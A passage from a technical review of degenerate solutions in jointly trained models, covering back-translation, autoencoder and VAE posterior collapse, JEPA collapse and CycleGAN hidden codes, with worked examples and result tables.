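### Why the right dictionary can be out of reach

In the languages without matching frequencies, all the nouns were equally common and sentences combined them without regard to meaning, so nothing in the text could have identified the right dictionary. In the experiment with matching frequencies, Guerin and colleagues made the most common word of each type much more common than the next, and so on down the list, with the same pattern in both languages. Counting the words and matching them by rank would have produced a very good translation, but the model scored 10.1 and translated the most common words no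 better than the rest.

The dictionary with "cat" and "dog" exchanged shows why. Suppose "cat" makes up 50 per cent of the English words and "dog" 30 per cent, with the same frequencies for "chat" and "chien". If G translates "chat" as "dog", F is trained to translate "dog" as "chat". F translates "cat" as "chien", so G is trained to translate "chien" as "cat". The swap therefore persists in both models. The frequencies affect how often each pair appears, but both models can still predict every target with certainty, so the loss is zero.

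The data contain enough information to identify the right dictionary, and distribution matching would reject the swapped one, but the back-translation loss doesn't use that information. Denoising teaches the decoder how common each French word is, but this matters mainly when the input leaves the choice of word in doubt, and little doubt remains once the two models agree on a wrong dictionary.

The results with 1,000 translated pairs are the best evidence for the anchor view. Training on the pairs alone scored 31.5 and back-translation alone scored 2.5, but combining them scored 96.0. The pairs gave both models a mostly consistent starting point, and the round trips extended it to the rest of the language. This also suggests that round trips carry real information, since most of the gain came after adding unpaired text. When the grammars differed, the combined scores were between 67 and 85.

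A dictionary covering every word helped less than the 1,000 pairs. When all six grammatical switches differed, the dictionary reached 28.3, compared with 84.8 for the pairs. The dictionary consisted of one-word sentences, which contain no information about word order.

### What natural languages may add

The same model scored about 25 BLEU between English and French but 10.1 on the artificial languages with matching frequencies, so natural languages must contain something the artificial ones lacked. This fits Guerin and colleagues' conjecture that shared patterns of meaning guide the training.

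They tested a crude version of this idea by dividing the words into lexical fields, such as clothing or astronomy, and building each sentence from a single field. With two equally common fields, the model put about 35 per cent of words in the right field in two runs and about 65 per cent in the other two, roughly as expected if nothing determined which field matched which. When one field was more common, the share was above half in all six runs, from 55 to 76 per cent. With ten fields of different sizes, it was between 27 and 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

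These results show that the model can use some information about meaning, but the effect on translation was small. BLEU was 9.2 and 10.7 with two lexical fields, depending on whether they were equally common, and 11.9 with ten. The languages with lexical fields also had uneven word frequencies, which alone gave a score of 10.1, so the fields added at most about two points. Guerin and colleagues instead compare these scores with the 2.5 they obtained without any such help, which is a less fair comparison. The explanation based on richer relationships between words is plausible, and the confusion between four and eight fits it, but these experiments don't confirm it.

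The experiments with artificial languages also leave out large-scale pretraining, an important part of recent systems. They used word vectors from a simple method, whereas later translation systems start from large models already trained on text in both languages. This pretraining can provide both a good starting point and information about which words correspond.

### Pretrained language models

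Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural machine translation with generative language models only*, used GPT-3 to start the back-translation loop. They had GPT-3 translate about 1,000 sentences in each direction, then used the results as prompt examples to generate millions more. They trained smaller models on those translations and put them through 40 rounds of back-translation. The best model reached 42.1 BLEU from English to French.

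In another version, each smaller model generated its own millions of translations, and GPT-3 supplied only the examples. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, started back-translation with very poor scores of 0.6 BLEU into French and 4.3 into English. Its scores rose and fell between rounds but eventually reached 30.5 and 27.2. BLEU measures only a model's output, and a model may have learned more than its first translations show, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that back-translation can't recover from a bad start. Han and colleagues believe their models had learned a good deal of French during pretraining and mainly needed training to use it.

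They also acknowledge that web text almost certainly contains English sentences alongside their French translations. Nobody labelled these as training pairs, but they could still have helped the model learn how the two languages correspond. "Unsupervised" therefore describes the later training more accurately than everything the model has learned. This may also explain why adding real examples made so little difference. With just three human translations in the prompts, one model's final score into French was 38.0, about the same as with 2,048.

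For languages that are rare on the web, a model can't count on such help. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, studied Odia, an Indian language, using Llama-3.2-3B. Their method alternates one batch of human-translated pairs with four batches of back-translation. It uses 40,000 unpaired sentences in each language. These are the chrF++ scores:

| Training | Human pairs | Into Odia | Into English |
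|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.2 | 17.8 |
| Self-distillation | 0 | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Back-translation | 0 | 19.4 | 27.1 |
| Back-translation | 100 | 36.2 | 48.7 |
| Back-translation | 1,000 | 41.3 | 55.2 |
| Human pairs only | 1,000 | 25.1 | 46.6 |
| Human pairs only | 10,000 | 40.9 | 59.7 |

Back-translation without any pairs helped, but the translations were still poor. With 100 pairs, it beat supervised training on 1,000. With 1,000 pairs, it roughly matched supervised training on 10,000 when translating into Odia, but not into English. When the model searched for its most probable intermediate translations instead of sampling them, it scored 45.4 into Odia and 61.3 into English, better than supervised training on 10,000 pairs in both directions.

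Self-distillation trains a model to reproduce its own translations, so the synthetic sentence is the target instead of the input. After three rounds, 99 per cent of the outputs that should have been in Odia contained no Odia script. Most were in English, and 22 per cent copied the source. Back-translation started with the same weak model but used real Odia as the target, so it still trained the model to write Odia even when the English inputs were bad.

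The choice of text still matters. The unpaired sentences in the main experiment came from the same collection as the test sentences. When Bathla and colleagues replaced them with general web text, back-translation still improved translation into Odia, from 25.1 to 34.1. In the other direction, it lowered the score from 46.6 to 42.6, below the score of the model trained on the 1,000 human pairs alone.

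## Autoencoders whose codes copy the input or say nothing

An autoencoder's code has no correct version, so its usefulness depends on what people want from it, such as features for classifying images. The simplest autoencoders are small enough that we can find all their solutions by hand.

### What a linear autoencoder determines

Suppose the input is a single number x. F multiplies it by a to get the code, and G multiplies the code by b. The reconstruction is abx, so for x = 1 the squared error is

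(1 − ab)²

The error is zero whenever ab = 1, for example with a = 2 and b = 0.5, or with a = −100 and b = −0.01. Training therefore determines only the product ab, so the code could be any nonzero multiple of x.

There is also a useless fixed point at a = b = 0, where the code is always zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to a is −2b(1 − ab), which is zero when b is zero, and the same holds with a and b exchanged. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that this is a saddle, so some small changes lower the loss. For example, raising both numbers to 0.1 lowers it from 1 to 0.98. Training that starts from small random numbers will normally escape this point.

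Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, changes these solutions. If it adds λ(a² + b²) to the loss with λ = 0.19, the only minima are a = b = 0.9 and a = b = −0.9. This fixes the size of the code but not its sign. Once λ exceeds 1, the zero code is the only minimum, because any reconstruction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error.

Longer inputs work in much the same way. Suppose the data are ten body measurements for each person, F and G are matrices, and the code has two numbers. The best code keeps the plane in which people differ most, the one spanned by the first two principal components. Kunin and colleagues credit Bourlard and Kamp with characterising the minima in 1988, and Baldi and Hornik with extending the analysis in 1989 to every point where the gradient vanishes. If the data vary by a different amount along each component, all of these points except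 the minima are saddles, so there is no worse local minimum for training to get stuck in.

The loss determines the plane but not the two numbers that describe a position in it. If F multiplies the code by any invertible matrix M, and G first multiplies by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The numbers might be a person's overall size and stoutness, or the sum and difference of these, or any other mixture that G can undo. A linear classifier trained on the code can undo the mixture too, so the choice of mixture doesn't limit what it can classify. But nobody can learn from the loss what the first number means. Nonlinear networks allow even more codes with the same loss, as the results on nonlinear ICA showed.

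### Copying, and how noise prevents it

If the code is as long as the input, the encoder and decoder can both pass everything through unchanged. This minimizes the plain reconstruction loss, as copying does in translation, but the network learns nothing about the data and would reproduce random static as accurately as a photograph.

A narrow code prevents F from copying the input in the linear case. Two numbers can't hold ten measurements, so F has to learn which variation to keep. The guarantee is weaker for a very flexible network. A single number with enough decimal places could give every training image its own label, and G could memorise the image for each label.

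Another solution is denoising, which Vincent and colleagues introduced for autoencoders in 2008. With a damaged input and a clean target, copying is no longer enough, as *Representation Learning* (2012) explains in a review of the field. In the brightness example, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, suppose the damage is random noise with a standard deviation of 5. These are the average squared errors of three ways to reconstruct the original brightness:

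| Reconstruction | Noisy 130 becomes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the noisy value | 130 | 25 |
| Always answer with the mean | 100 | 225 |
| Move a tenth of the way to the mean | 127 | 22.5 |

Moving a tenth of the way is the best correction. Images with brightness 127 are more common than those with brightness 133, so a reading of 130 is more likely to be too high than too low.

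Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove that the same reasoning holds for any smooth distribution. If p(x) is the density of the data and σ² is the variance of the noise, then for small noise the best reconstruction is approximately

r(x) = x + σ² × (the gradient of log p(x))

The gradient, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. In the brightness example, it is −30/225 at 130, so the formula gives 126.7, close to the exact answer of 127. For photographs, the correction points from a slightly damaged image towards more plausible ones. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the result to 2011 work by Vincent, which established it for certain autoencoders. Alain and Bengio's version doesn't depend on the network's design, but it assumes unlimited capacity,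 unlimited data and perfect training.

They also show why noise has this effect. When the noise is small, the denoising loss is roughly the ordinary reconstruction error plus the noise variance σ² times the squared sensitivity of the reconstruction to its input. This second term penalizes copying, which is equally sensitive to changes in every direction. The best reconstruction is sensitive only to changes in the directions in which real data vary.

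With noise, copying is not a fixed point of a flexible enough network, and the solution that replaces it contains information about the data. But the theorem describes only the combined map from input to reconstruction, so F can still scramble the code in any way that G can unscramble.

### When an empty code is optimal

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code instead of the input. For each input, F produces a distribution over codes, usually a bell curve with its own mean and spread. G then reconstructs the input from a random draw z. Training minimises the average of

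−log G(x|z) + KL(F(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where p(z) is a prior, a fixed distribution that is the same for every input. This is the bound from the EM interpretation of back-translation, with its sign reversed and a code in place of the French sentence. The KL term is zero if F gives every input the same distribution p(z), and on average it is at least the number of bits that the code carries about the input.

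The KL term therefore penalizes information in the code, so including information lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the penalty. That depends on how well G can predict the text without it. For example, the data might be four equally likely sentences, "The cat sleeps", "The dog sleeps", "It rains" and "It snows". A strong decoder chooses each word based on the words before it, while a weak one chooses each word independently of the others. The table gives the losses in bits, assuming that F encodes the information in as few bits as possible.

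| What the code contains | KL term | Reconstruction, strong decoder | Total | Reconstruction, weak decoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Animal or weather | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The exact sentence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without a code, the weak decoder also produces nonsense such as "It cat sleeps", so it needs 4 bits. One bit of code prevents this. The strong decoder can already produce the four sentences in the right proportions, so each bit added to the code only removes one bit from the decoder's share. The total stays the same, which makes an empty code a degenerate minimum.

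In practice, the empty code usually has the lower loss. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) note in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that the total loss also includes the gap between F's distribution and the ideal one, given G. A bell curve rarely matches the ideal distribution of an informative code, but it easily matches the prior. If the gap is 0.1 bits, the informative code's loss rises from 2 bits to 2.1, while the empty code's stays at 2. Chen and colleagues conclude that a VAE with a powerful enough decoder should ignore its code even if training is perfect. Posterior collapse is the name for this outcome, in which F's distribution equals the prior for every input.

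They also use the effect deliberately. If G receives only a small window of neighbouring pixels, it can model texture by itself but not the shapes of objects. The code then has to represent the shapes, which may be what people want from it.

### The dispute over posterior collapse

Posterior collapse was already known in text models. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained a VAE whose decoder was a recurrent network that predicts each word from the previous ones. In most runs, the KL term went to zero and the model behaved like an ordinary language model. In their explanation, the code is too noisy to help early in training, so G learns to predict words without it, and then almost no gradient reaches F.

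They tried two remedies. The first set the weight of the KL term to zero and raised it gradually, so that F could learn an informative code before the term fully penalized it. The second removed some or all of the previous words from G's input. The table shows the average negative log-probability per sentence on a standard collection of English text. The figures for the VAE are upper limits and include the KL term.

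| What the decoder sees | Language model without a code | VAE | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| No previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

When the previous words were hidden, the code reduced the reconstruction loss by more than its penalty added. When the words were visible, the penalty was 2 and the reduction was only 1, even though Bowman and colleagues had restricted their search to models that used the code at all. These numbers fit Chen and colleagues' explanation better than the one about early training, since an empty code would have given a total loss of about 100, slightly lower than with the code.

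Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, found that weak decoders can also ignore the code. (The ELBO is the VAE objective with its sign reversed.) They traced this to the variance that the decoder attributes to noise. In the brightness example, the data have a variance of 225. If G attributes 25 to noise, the model fits best when the code explains the other 200. If G attributes 400 to noise, that is already more variation than the data contain, so the model fits best when G ignores the code.

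The same thing happens when training uses the exact probability of the data, without F or a KL term. Lucas and colleagues prove that for linear VAEs the training objective adds no local maxima to those of the exact probability. They also find that the separate noise F adds to each number in the code is useful, because it makes the best linear solution recover the individual principal components, not just the plane they span, provided that their variances differ.

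They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200-number codes on handwritten digits. They counted a number in the code as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 for at least 99 per cent of the images.

| Initial noise variance | Collapsed if the variance stays fixed | Collapsed if training adjusts it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.88% | 73.75% |
| 1 | 27.38% | 47.88% |
| 0.1 | 3.25% | 29.25% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.00% |
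| 0.001 | 0% | 27.00% |

The best value of the objective came from starting the variance at 1 and adjusting it during training. That run left nearly half the numbers unused, so fewer collapsed numbers did not mean a better model. The right-hand column also shows that the initial variance matters. All five runs ended with similar noise variances, between 1.18 and 1.32, but the one that started at 10 used far less of its code. Lucas and colleagues suggest that local optima contribute to collapse in deep VAEs, although they don't in the linear case when training adjusts the variance. The team also reports that gradually raising the KL weight often only delays collapse, which typically returns once the weight reaches its full value.

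Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the noise argument to nonlinear networks. They derive a threshold for the assumed noise variance above which the whole code collapses, equal to the largest variance of the data in any direction. In artificial data with a largest variance of 1, the KL term fell to zero as the assumed noise variance passed 1. Part of the code can collapse well below this threshold, since the data vary less in most directions.

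In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) attribute the problem to the model and the data, not to training or the KL term. They prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if G gives the data the same probability for every code. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the data is proportional to the prior times the probability G gives the data under that code. If G's probability is the same for every code, the posterior equals the prior.

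Wang and colleagues give the example of a data set with two well-separated clusters and a code that can take two values. Each value can stand for one cluster, or both can stand for the whole data set, because the decoder G is flexible enough to produce both clusters from either value. Both solutions give the data the highest possible probability, so the collapsed one is a degenerate minimum. Wang and colleagues rule it out by building decoders in which different codes always produce different distributions. But the difference can be tiny, so this restriction prevents exact collapse without guaranteeing that the code carries much information. The theorem also doesn't predict which of two equally good solutions training will find.

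Much of the dispute goes away if the word "collapse" covers several different problems, as Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, argue. They distinguish five, which fall into the following classes:

| Source of the collapse | Status of the collapsed solution |
|---|---|
| The code has more numbers than the data require | Part of the best solution, and harmless |
| Somebody fixes the decoder's noise variance too high | Degenerate minimum |
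| The decoder can choose a different noise variance for every code | Degenerate minimum, with no lower limit on the loss |
| The decoder can model the data without the code | Degenerate minimum |
| A deep network gets stuck | Another fixed point, with a higher loss than the best solution |

Dai and colleagues mainly study networks that get stuck during training. They prove that even a slight nonlinearity in the decoder can create a local minimum with an empty code, although another solution reconstructs the data perfectly. They also found that ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL term, reconstructed their training data worse as the networks became deeper. Better training could help with this problem but would not affect the degenerate minima, which require a different decoder, noise level or objective. More recently, *λ-VAE* (2026) describes collapse as self-reinforcing once it begins,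 and proposes equalising variances to stop it.

### When the target is also a code

Reconstruction forces F to keep details that may not matter, such as the position of every blade of grass. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) and related methods therefore train the network to predict the code of one view of an image from the code of another, such as a different crop. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) explains that F can then discard unpredictable details, but it can also satisfy the objective by giving every input the same code.

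The problem appears with a single number. Let x and x′ be two views of the same image, and let their codes be wx and wx′. Suppose the views share a component with a variance of 1, and each adds its own variation with a variance of 0.25. If a predictor multiplies the first code by p, the average squared error is

w²(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)

The part in brackets is never below 0.45, so any code that carries information has a positive loss. Setting w = 0 gives a constant code with zero loss, which is a degenerate minimum. In ordinary autoencoders and back-translation, by contrast, constant output from F has a high loss because the target is real data.

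Codes can also collapse partially. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all codes are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, in which they occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Even without collapse, the individual numbers in a code have no fixed meaning. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if the predictions are perfect, one can multiply all codes by any invertible matrix and keep the predictions perfect by adjusting the predictor, as in a linear autoencoder.

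### Avoiding collapse by changing the path

One way to avoid a constant code is to use targets that stay fixed during training. A constant code then no longer minimises the error, because it can't match targets that differ from image to image. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) reports training a network to predict the codes produced by another network with fixed random parameters. A linear classifier trained on the learned codes correctly identified 18.8 per cent of images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 1.4 per cent for codes from the random network. The accuracy was still low because random codes are poor targets.

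In BYOL, the target improves as training proceeds. The target network is a slowly moving average of the network being trained, and a predictor uses the trained network's output to predict the target network's output. SimSiam, a simpler method, uses the current network as the target. Both apply a stop-gradient, so each update treats the target as a constant, even though the target changes between updates.

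Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain how this works in linear networks. In the one-number example, with SimSiam's stop-gradient and very small steps, their equations reduce to

- the change in w is proportional to pw(1 − 1.25p);
- the change in p is proportional to w²(1 − 1.25p).

Both w and p stop changing when p reaches 0.8, whatever the value of w. Starting from w = 1 and p = 0.5, both grow until p = 0.8 and w is about 1.18. The squared error rises from 0.56 to 0.63 because the update ignores the effect of w on the target. Training settles at a useful code that isn't a minimum of the squared error.

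Removing either component causes collapse. Without the predictor, p is always 1, so w shrinks by an amount proportional to 0.25w at every step and approaches zero. Without the stop-gradient, training lowers the squared error directly, and w also goes to zero. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports a similar pattern in full-sized networks. SimSiam's accuracy was 66.62 per cent, but it was only 1 per cent when both branches had a predictor or when the stop-gradient was on the predictor's input instead of the target.

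These methods change only the path of training. The constant code is still a fixed point, and some starting points lead to it. If training starts at w = 0.3 and p = −0.5, for example, w shrinks to zero and p settles at −0.4. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that blocking the gradient through the target provably prevents collapse, at least for linear encoders. But the analyses behind this assume that the predictor is always optimal. In the example, p would then stay at 0.8 and w would never move, so the encoder would neither collapse nor learn. Tian and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they repeatedly replaced a linear predictor with the calculated best one, accuracy on a standard image test was 32 to 41 per cent, compared with 74 to 75 per cent when the predictor learned gradually.

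Their theory also explains why weight decay helps. Without it, the difference between w² and p² in the example never changes, so the starting point has a permanent effect. Weight decay gradually removes the difference, so the encoder has to learn whatever the predictor learns. In their experiments, weight decay raised accuracy from about 71 to 74.5 per cent. They also designed a method that avoids a bad start by setting the predictor from the principal components of its input. It reached 72.4 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 69.9 per cent for a linear predictor trained in the usual way.

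### Avoiding collapse by changing the objective

If the loss includes a variance term, a constant code no longer minimises it. Suppose the term is a penalty of (1 − |w|)² whenever |w| is below 1. At w = 0 the penalty is 1, while at w = 1 the best predictor gives a total loss of 0.45, so the minimum is at a nonzero w. With longer codes, a lower limit on the variance of each number isn't enough, because every number could be a copy of the first. VICReg (2022) therefore also penalises correlations between the numbers. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) sets lower limits on the overall scale of the codes and on their spectrum, which describes how the variance is spread across directions.

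Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA specifies the whole distribution of the codes. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects the codes in each batch onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. If every possible projection matches, the codes must follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in all directions. A constant code incurs a large penalty, so LeJEPA needs neither a stop-gradient nor a separate target network. It reached 79 per cent on ImageNet with a large network. As with other Gaussian codes, a perfect match doesn't determine the codes' rotation.

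The penalty is much weaker against dimensional collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (November 2026), Das and Chaudhari searched for batches of 256 codes that occupied only some of their 64 dimensions but still had a low SIGReg penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted all the batches they found that occupied 48 dimensions, and 90 per cent of those that occupied 32. Using more random directions didn't help the test detect the collapse, but using larger batches did.

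They explain this by comparing two sources of variation. If codes occupy only r of d dimensions, the variance of their projections differs between directions, and these differences have a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Even for a perfectly round cloud, the variance measured in a batch of ℓ codes fluctuates by chance, with a variance of about 2/ℓ. For 256 codes this is 0.008, so the signal is barely larger than the noise. With 1,024 codes the noise falls to 0.002, and the test rejects the collapsed batches.

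Das and Chaudhari constructed these batches by minimising the penalty directly, so the batches show what the objective allows but not what training usually produces. But they also found that the codes of trained LeJEPA networks had far fewer effective dimensions than were available. Le (2026), however, found nearly equal variance in all directions on four smaller data sets in *UR-JEPA*. The difference may come from code length, since Le used 32 dimensions and Das and Chaudhari's formula implies that, for a given proportion of lost dimensions, the signal gets weaker as codes get longer.

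Unequal variance may not be a fault. Das and Chaudhari show that the prediction term favours shorter codes for images whose views disagree, such as a ferret that is partly hidden. In a round Gaussian cloud, by contrast, the length of a code is independent of its direction, so the two parts of LeJEPA's objective conflict. They replaced SIGReg with penalties on the distribution of lengths and the distribution of angles between codes. These are the results on a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories:

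| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Lengths, angles and independence between length and direction | 79.98% |
| Lengths and angles only | 81.00% |

Requiring independence, as the Gaussian target does, lowered accuracy. Codes with the right lengths and angles provably can't collapse even without this requirement, because the variance in every direction stays close to 1. A refined version, PolarReg, reached 82.42 per cent accuracy.

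Le objects to the Gaussian target for a different reason. Natural data usually vary in far fewer ways than a code has dimensions, so a code that fills every dimension equally may describe them poorly. Le's alternative concentrated almost all the variance in 20 to 25 of the 32 dimensions and still classified about 96 per cent of satellite images correctly on one test. *MM-LeJEPA* derives a correlated Gaussian target for data that combine several kinds of input. According to *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, no fixed shape for the target distribution is right for every purpose if the later tasks are unknown. Choosing a target distribution therefore means making an assumption about those tasks, which somebody has to supply from outside the loop.

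## Hidden codes between models trained together

Unlike an autoencoder's code, an intermediate such as a street map or an English sentence has to make sense to people. It can look right to them even if G reconstructs the input from details they can't see. When the intermediate is text, people can see every word and still not know what information G decodes from them.

### Roof details in a blank map

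The best-known case comes from early work on unpaired image translation. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They then tried a new photograph showing a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F rendered the roof as solid grey, as a map should, and G turned the map back into a photograph with the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with other image collections.

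The map must therefore have contained the dots. Chu and colleagues increased the contrast in areas of the map that looked blank and found a fine pattern that did not appear in a real map treated the same way.

They then disturbed the maps before passing them to G, and measured how much the reconstructions changed:

- Random noise on each pixel did almost as much damage as any noise could once its standard deviation reached 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels. People can't see a change that small.
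- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Noise of the same strength that varied smoothly across the image had little effect.

The roads and blocks people read on a map are also smooth at this scale, so G got most of its information from the fine pattern and little from the visible map.

The pattern had some structure. Chu and colleagues took two copies of a photograph, pasted a tree onto a different part of a grass field in each, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. But adding one of these changes to an unrelated map didn't always produce a tree.

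### How training produces the code

Chu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing it with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network produce a chosen output. They took a map y and a photograph x* of a different place, then adjusted the map's pixels by gradient descent to reduce ‖G(y) − x*‖. A change too faint to see could make G produce the chosen photograph from almost any map.

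The cycle loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, has almost the same form, except that training adjusts F's parameters instead of the pixels of one map. Since gradient descent can find these maps one at a time, Chu and colleagues think it almost certainly also trains F to produce them. Training adjusts G to reduce the same loss, which makes G more responsive to the pattern. They support this with the finding that the change needed to control G became smaller as training went on.

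The one-number autoencoder from the previous section shows why a faint pattern is enough. Let d be 1 for a dotted roof and −1 for a plain one. F adds a·d to the map's brightness, and G multiplies that signal by b to recover d. The squared error is (1 − ab)², which is zero when a = 1 and b = 1, and also when a = 0.01 and b = 100. The network that checks whether maps look real penalizes a large a, but nothing penalizes a large b, so training can settle on a faint signal and a very sensitive G.

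This also explains the damage from noise. Noise with a standard deviation of n that reaches G adds b²n² to the squared error. With b = 100 and n = 0.01, the added error is 1, as large as the error if G always output zero.

### How much a map can hold

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 in total, each usually stored in eight bits. If F uses only the last bit of each value, which is the difference between a brightness of 200 and 201, it can hide 196,608 bits, or 24 kilobytes, in the map with no visible change. The uncompressed photograph takes up 192 kilobytes, but JPEG compression can often reduce a photograph to an eighth of its size, here 24 kilobytes, with little visible loss. F also doesn't need to store the whole photograph, because the visible map already shows the roads and buildings. Researchers have also trained networks to hide images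 on purpose. According to *Style as Cover* (2026), Baluja's networks can embed a full-colour image in another of the same resolution.

Noise reduces this capacity but does not eliminate it. If the signal is one brightness level and the noise is three, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/9), or about 0.076 bits per colour value. That still comes to 1.8 kilobytes for the whole image.

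### Why F needs somewhere to put the information

Hidden codes are especially likely when one collection holds more information than the other. Suppose there are four equally likely photographs: a house with a dark roof, a house with a light roof, an empty road and a road with a car. The correct maps show only "house" or "road". A photograph carries 2 bits and its map carries 1, so the cycle loss penalises even a correct map. F can remove the penalty for houses by drawing them in two almost identical shades of grey, one for each roof.

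Real maps use only one of those shades, so a perfect realism check would detect the difference. The hidden code survives because the network that performs the check is imperfect. It is therefore not a degenerate minimum of CycleGAN's full objective, unlike the solutions that differ by an automorphism. Harley, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation*, expect a better-trained check to rule out fine patterns and push the information into more visible features. They saw such visible changes when CycleGAN translated photographs of a face into computer-generated images. It sometimes turned a closed mouth into a smile, then restored the original expression when it translated the image back.

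Hidden codes can also appear when the two sets of images contain equal information. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) translated images of one animated person into another performing the same action, with the same background and lighting. Each image had exactly one counterpart, so the visible picture could have held everything G needed. The reconstructions were still very sensitive to faint noise, which suggests a hidden code was present.

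### Adding noise and measuring honesty

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two defences. The first adds noise to F's output before G receives it. In the one-number example, if G adjusts as well as it can, the squared error is n²/(a² + n²). With n = 0.01, a signal of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.5, while a signal of 0.1 leaves about 0.01. Noise therefore favours stronger signals, which are easier for the realism check to detect. The second defence adds a network that takes an original image and its reconstruction together and predicts which is which. F and G train to make its predictions wrong.

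The "honesty" score measures the hidden code by how much G's error rises when each colour in F's output is replaced with the nearest colour that real maps use. A large rise means that G was relying on shades that don't belong on a map. The tests used aerial photographs and scenes from a video game, for which the "map" labels every pixel as road, car, tree and so on. Lower is better for honesty and noise sensitivity, and higher is better for accuracy.

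| Images | Training | Honesty score | Noise sensitivity | Accuracy of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 22.6% |
| Game | With noise | 9.2 | 94 | 24.0% |
| Game | With guessing network | 11.4 | 213 | 23.7% |
| Aerial | CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 23.3% |
| Aerial | With noise | 12.3 | 222 | 24.2% |
| Aerial | With guessing network | 7.5 | 235 | 24.1% |

Both defences reduced the honesty score by 44 to 67 per cent, but the labels became only about one percentage point more accurate. Training on matched pairs reached 40.4 per cent on the game and 30.1 per cent on the aerial photographs. Most of the mistakes therefore had another cause. In one example, the original CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, and G still restored the car perfectly. With the hidden code removed, training penalises such a mistake, but F still has to find the right label.

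A good honesty score doesn't guarantee a good map either. When Bashkirova and colleagues added a cycle loss to MUNIT, another translation method, it scored 2.5 on the game, but only 12.6 per cent of its labels were correct. The score also doesn't detect codes that use permitted colours, such as a few pixels labelled "tree" in the wrong place. With the guessing network, F's output still contained hidden information about road markings.

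Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) also used noise in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*. They report that hidden "watermarks" largely prevented a CycleGAN from learning to label images.

### Filtering the picture

A filter can target fine detail, whereas noise damages everything in the image. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (2019), Porav, Musat and Newman placed a denoising network between F and G. They wanted to turn daytime photographs into night-time training data for other models, and their method produced better data than an ordinary CycleGAN.

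In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues compared this denoiser with added noise and with a simpler filter that removes the upper half of the image's frequencies. Their F turned drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images. In one severe case, an ordinary CycleGAN produced an image with a single visible nucleus, yet G restored almost the entire drawing from it. Such an image is useless for training a program to find nuclei, because the drawing labels nuclei that the image doesn't show.

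A program for detecting nuclei was trained on the images from each method and tested on real images. Precision is the share of detected nuclei that were correct, and F1 also accounts for missed nuclei.

| Step between F and G | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Noise | 67.7% | 44.5% |
| Denoiser | 77.3% | 62.4% |
| Frequency filter | 85.6% | 67.4% |

For these figures, a detected nucleus had to match the real outline closely. Under a looser standard, the denoiser's F1 was slightly higher than the filter's, at 74.7 per cent against 74.0. Results with noise varied widely between runs, probably because noise made training less stable.

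The denoiser reduced the hidden code but didn't fully remove it, since some nuclei missing from an image still reappeared in the reconstructed drawing. Utz and colleagues saw no such cases with the frequency filter. But with every method, the images still differed from the original drawings, so they used G's reconstructed drawings as labels instead. The filter made G's drawings agree with the images, which was enough for their purpose, even though F's translation was still inaccurate.

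### Preventing G from adapting

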